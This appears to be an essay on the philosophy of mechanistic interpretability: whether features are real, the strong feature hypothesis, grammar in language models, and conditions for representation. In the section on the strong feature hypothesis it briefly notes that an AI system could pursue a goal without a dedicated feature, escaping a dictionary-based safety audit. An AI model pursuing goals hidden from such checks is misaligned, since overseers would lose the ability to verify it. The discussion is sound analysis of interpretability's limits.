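Researchers can agree about the results of an experiment like Bal's and still disagree about what those results mean. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says mechanistic interpretability is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, and adds that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. Some disputes are therefore about what counts as a description rather than about the networks themselves.

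### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend an openly realist view. Their argument starts from the fact that networks generalise, giving good answers on inputs absent from their training data. A network can memorise randomly labelled examples, but it can't generalise from them, because nothing connects their labels to those of new examples. So a network that generalises must have learned regularities in its data.

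Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. A system has structure if the process that generates it takes fewer bits to state than the observations do. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They don't think every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They think a network builds structure as it learns to generalise, and that this structure is an implicit explanation of what the network does. They call the ideal statement of it the ur-explanation.

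A researcher's account of a network is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts match the network's activations, layer by layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. For example, an account of a Pizza network as adding by the Clock method would predict the right sums but the wrong intermediate states.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument to support their claim that researchers can find the ur-explanation. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first argue that a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its representations did not roughly correspond to things in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations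 should under intervention, it would be a miracle if the account were wrong about how the network works. They conclude that features are real, as variables in the computation, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

An experiment in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) shows a weakness in the first use of the argument. Freeborn trained a small network to reproduce a landscape whose short formula has one term each for ripples, a peak and a crater. The network has only about 700 adjustable numbers and learned from 262,144 points, so it compresses the data a great deal. But a network of this type can only join flat pieces together, so it approximates the landscape with many small facets. It can predict the height well without having one part for the peak and another for the crater.

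Freeborn accepts that networks often capture real patterns in Dennett's sense, but calls their understanding "fractured". The networks' variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is spread over many fragments that each work locally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these fragments are structure too, though they allow that some networks rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb. If the fragments are structure, researchers still have something to extract, but it is less likely to resemble the concepts people use.

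The second use of the argument fails if a method can succeed whatever the network does. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained predicted the results of swaps almost perfectly even in random networks, and the maps' flexibility explains that success without a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard by requiring explanations to match the activations at each layer. Their example of success is the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They admit that some other explanations fit less well layer by layer, and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of the model.

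Faithfulness also doesn't single out one explanation. A complete list of the arithmetic that a network performs on an input is perfectly faithful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is a formal proof that the network produces its output for that input. But it is long and unilluminating, so they don't consider it a good explanation. Researchers therefore need another criterion for how much detail to leave out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the interpreter. Someone who wants to steer a model can use a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. The choice of method also adds assumptions. For instance, a TopK SAE discards weak latents, so using one means assuming that a latent is rarely both weak and important.

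### Whether people could understand the structure

A neural network could be full of structure that no human can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that humans can understand networks the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either form and don't define the class. Any computer can simulate any other, and they hope that human minds are universal in a similar way. If so, a person with enough time, good explanations and external memory could come to understand any concept that a network uses.

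If the principle is true, people can learn whatever the machines learn. It is false if networks depend heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which have no workable translation into human terms. Better tools would not remove this barrier, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers should then consider working on something else. As machines took over more of science, people would come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human had.

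Some prominent researchers are pessimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote his argument that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. But simple rules can be hard to find. The networks trained to multiply looked patternless until researchers reordered the numbers, and the new order can be explained in a paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that good explanations exist, not that they are easy to find.

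However, their standard for a short explanation is too lenient. They suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights. A length equal to the number of weights raised to the power 0.9 would qualify, but for GPT-2 Small that is about 19 million symbols, which is more than anyone could take in.

Realism doesn't depend on Explanatory Optimism. Dennett counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone can recognise it, so a concept alien to humans could be as real as any other.

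### Features as useful tools

Other researchers think of features mainly as tools. Paulo and Belrose took this view of SAE latents after their retraining experiments. Williams and colleagues defend a broader version of it. They argue that feature splitting seems like a problem only if one assumes there is a single correct decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition may depend on the aim, so the best units for controlling a model's output may not be the best ones for detecting deception.

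An interpretation judged by its usefulness can still fail if researchers state what it is meant to do. For example, a latent that activates for other dogs but not for labradors is a bad dog detector, whether or not it is a real feature. Without a stated aim, any odd result could count as one more useful perspective.

Williams and colleagues deny that any single decomposition has a special claim to be the true one, but they do not deny that features are real. A stricter pragmatist, who holds that features are merely useful, still has to explain why some interventions have the predicted effect in cases that were not used to find the feature.

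### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further and holds that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each of which stands for something a person can understand on its own. If so, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and researchers could confirm that a model is safe by checking every entry. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

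Supporters can point out that larger SAEs keep producing more latents that people can interpret. Language models can also output facts for which nobody has found a latent, which suggests that still larger dictionaries would contain more of them. But this second argument fails if a network can store a fact without giving it a direction.

A unit in a neural network might not have a meaning of its own, just as some variables in computer programs don't. A program that repeats an operation ten times uses a counter, which has an exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network contained a counter, a researcher who tried to label it by reading the texts that activate it would probably fail to identify it.

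Some knowledge may not be in any single unit. Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may contain an explicit copy of the board, but it can't choose a move by consulting an endless series of further boards, so at some point the knowledge has to lie in how the program works. When it picks a move after searching thousands of continuations, some internal state records the move, but there may be no state that records why it was picked. In the same way, an AI system could pursue a goal without having a feature for that goal, and someone who checked every entry in a dictionary of features would miss it.

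Finding a feature may also only postpone the explanation. For example, finding a latent for Arabic text doesn't show whether the network recognises the alphabet or something about the grammar. A dictionary of features with a separate entry for every combination of colour and shape doesn't show which combinations have a colour or shape in common. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a man with a perfect memory similarly gives every number its own name, without seeing that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

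It is unclear whether anyone holds the hypothesis in its strictest form, but common methods assume parts of it. For example, automated interpretability scores depend on whether a short description fits the texts that activate a latent, so a counter would score badly no matter how important it was. The addition network is an exception to the simplest version, because its basic unit is a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

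SAEs can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. Finding an example of a dangerous feature only requires that some dangerous features have directions of their own, but proving that a model has none requires something close to the strong hypothesis, which the evidence so far doesn't support.

### Is grammar in the network?

Linguists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about grammar. It began when Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argued, in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, that language models have learned real linguistic structure. One of their examples is subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one when the subject was plural, and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. People produce the right verb in such sentences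 about 85% of the time.

When the subject comes right before the verb, a model can choose the correct verb either by following the grammatical rule or by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Ahuja and colleagues, whose work Futrell and Mahowald describe, trained models only on text of this kind, so both rules fitted it equally well. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are".

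Futrell and Mahowald call grammar a real pattern in Dennett's sense. They think it explains and predicts how people and models use language, and that it is real even if no dedicated circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it. They compare grammar to belief. Most people believe the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably no stored item in their heads for that belief, but it is still useful to say they believe it.

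Nefdt and Ladyman ask in response whether the pattern is in the language or in the head. They also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald have the idea of real patterns somewhat backwards. In the Game of Life, simple low-level rules produce complex higher-level patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe something like the reverse, with a simple theory above a complicated brain or network. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the Game of Life is the wrong comparison. They point out that Dennett developed his account with beliefs in mind, and that beliefs are also simple to describe but very complicated underneath.

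This answers the point about simplicity, but not the question of where the pattern is. A grammar rule may shorten the description of a set of sentences without shortening the description of a model's activations as it reads them. Similarly, addition is a real pattern in the answers of both the Clock and Pizza networks, but knowing this isn't enough to work out which method either network uses. Grammar could be a real pattern in English, in a model's behaviour and in its activations, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

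The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks Futrell and Mahowald claim too little. In a commentary on their article, he argues that language models implement specific algorithms to solve linguistic tasks, and that researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether these are the algorithms linguists have proposed. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such tests but expect less clear results. They cite Sutter and colleagues as a warning that a method can be flexible enough to find structure that isn't there. They consider more modest findings typical, such as an intervention on one part of a network that reveals structure shared by related constructions. They add that anyone who demands a circuit that carries out a linguistic function exactly won't find one in a brain either.

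Another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article describes a case in which the researchers knew which theory a network had learned from. The linguist Tom McCoy and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that a formal theory of syllables allows, to give it a bias towards such languages. It could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. Given far more data, it could also learn languages that the theory rules out, so the network's bias made these languages unlikely rather than impossible. McCoy suggests that the theory may be an idealised, higher-level description of the network. If so, researchers should expect only an approximate match between a language model and a linguistic theory, even if the theory is broadly right about the model.

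### What it takes to represent something

A pattern can be real without representing anything. A glider in the Game of Life is not about anything, whereas a feature for plural subjects is supposed to be about subjects. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for such claims, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase. An activation $h(x)$ represents a property $Z$ of the input $x$ if it meets all three:

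- **Information:** $h(x)$ carries enough information about $Z$ for a probe to predict $Z$ from it.
- **Use:** the network uses this information, so removing it makes the network worse at a relevant task.
- **Misrepresentation:** putting the activation from an input that has $Z$ into a run on an input that lacks it makes the network more likely to treat the second input as if it had $Z$.

Suppose $Z$ is the property of having a plural subject. A probe should detect from the activation whether the subject is plural, and removing this information should make the model worse at choosing verbs. Copying the activation from "The keys" into a run on "The key" should make the model more likely to continue with "are". This last condition matters because a representation must be able to be wrong. If a state could never be wrong, representing plural subjects would be no different from representing whatever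 happens to cause the state.

The conditions rule out some features that researchers have found. The parts of speech that a probe can read from BERT meet the first condition, but there is little evidence that they meet the second. Some of Bal's latents were good for steering but never fired when the feature they matched was present, so they fail the first condition. The board in Othello-GPT meets the conditions much better, because it passed tests with both probes and edits.

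Even a state that meets all three conditions may have an uncertain meaning. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. If every cat-shaped thing in the test pictures is a cat, a probe and an intervention will give the same results whichever the state represents. Pictures of cat-shaped cushions could distinguish the two interpretations. Some philosophers hold that meaning depends on structural correspondence rather than information. On that view, the circle for the days of the week represents them partly because neighbouring points stand for neighbouring days, and no point would have its meaning by itself.

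### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose one later component of a network responds to anything blue and another responds only to blue squares. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could include both facts in a single ur-explanation, while Williams and colleagues could say that the network has two useful decompositions. Both groups would expect the same result from every experiment, so this part of their disagreement is about words. It is also about words if two dictionaries convert perfectly into each other and nothing in the later layers favours either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can then call the ur-explanation unique only if they count the two dictionaries as one explanation.

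Definitions can also settle the question of reality too easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that, among other things, refer to real entities. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed it describes a chain of causes, but the explanation fails because there is no aether. Even if researchers who regard features as useful fictions correctly predict the result of every intervention, their explanations are not mechanistic by this definition, but they could simply use another name for their work.

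Futrell and Mahowald call grammar real even where it has no circuit of its own. Someone who reserves "real" for things that an intervention can change might instead call grammar an accurate description, without disagreeing with them about any sentence or activation. Their dispute with Millière is more substantive, because he expects future interventions to identify definite algorithms and they expect a less tidy result. Millière's view would gain support if one linear map aligned a linguist's algorithm with a model across many constructions not used to train the map, while Futrell and Mahowald's would gain support if every construction needed a new map.

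The strong feature hypothesis and Explanatory Optimism are also claims about facts. Researchers can test them by replacing as much of a network as possible with the parts they can explain and measuring how well it still works. The addition network did slightly better when Nanda and colleagues replaced its scores with their formula. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart did only about as well as it had after 12% of its training, and they had not explained all the pieces they kept. Better methods may improve on this result. If the methods stopped improving while a large gap in performance remained, even the weak form of Explanatory Optimism would be hard to defend.
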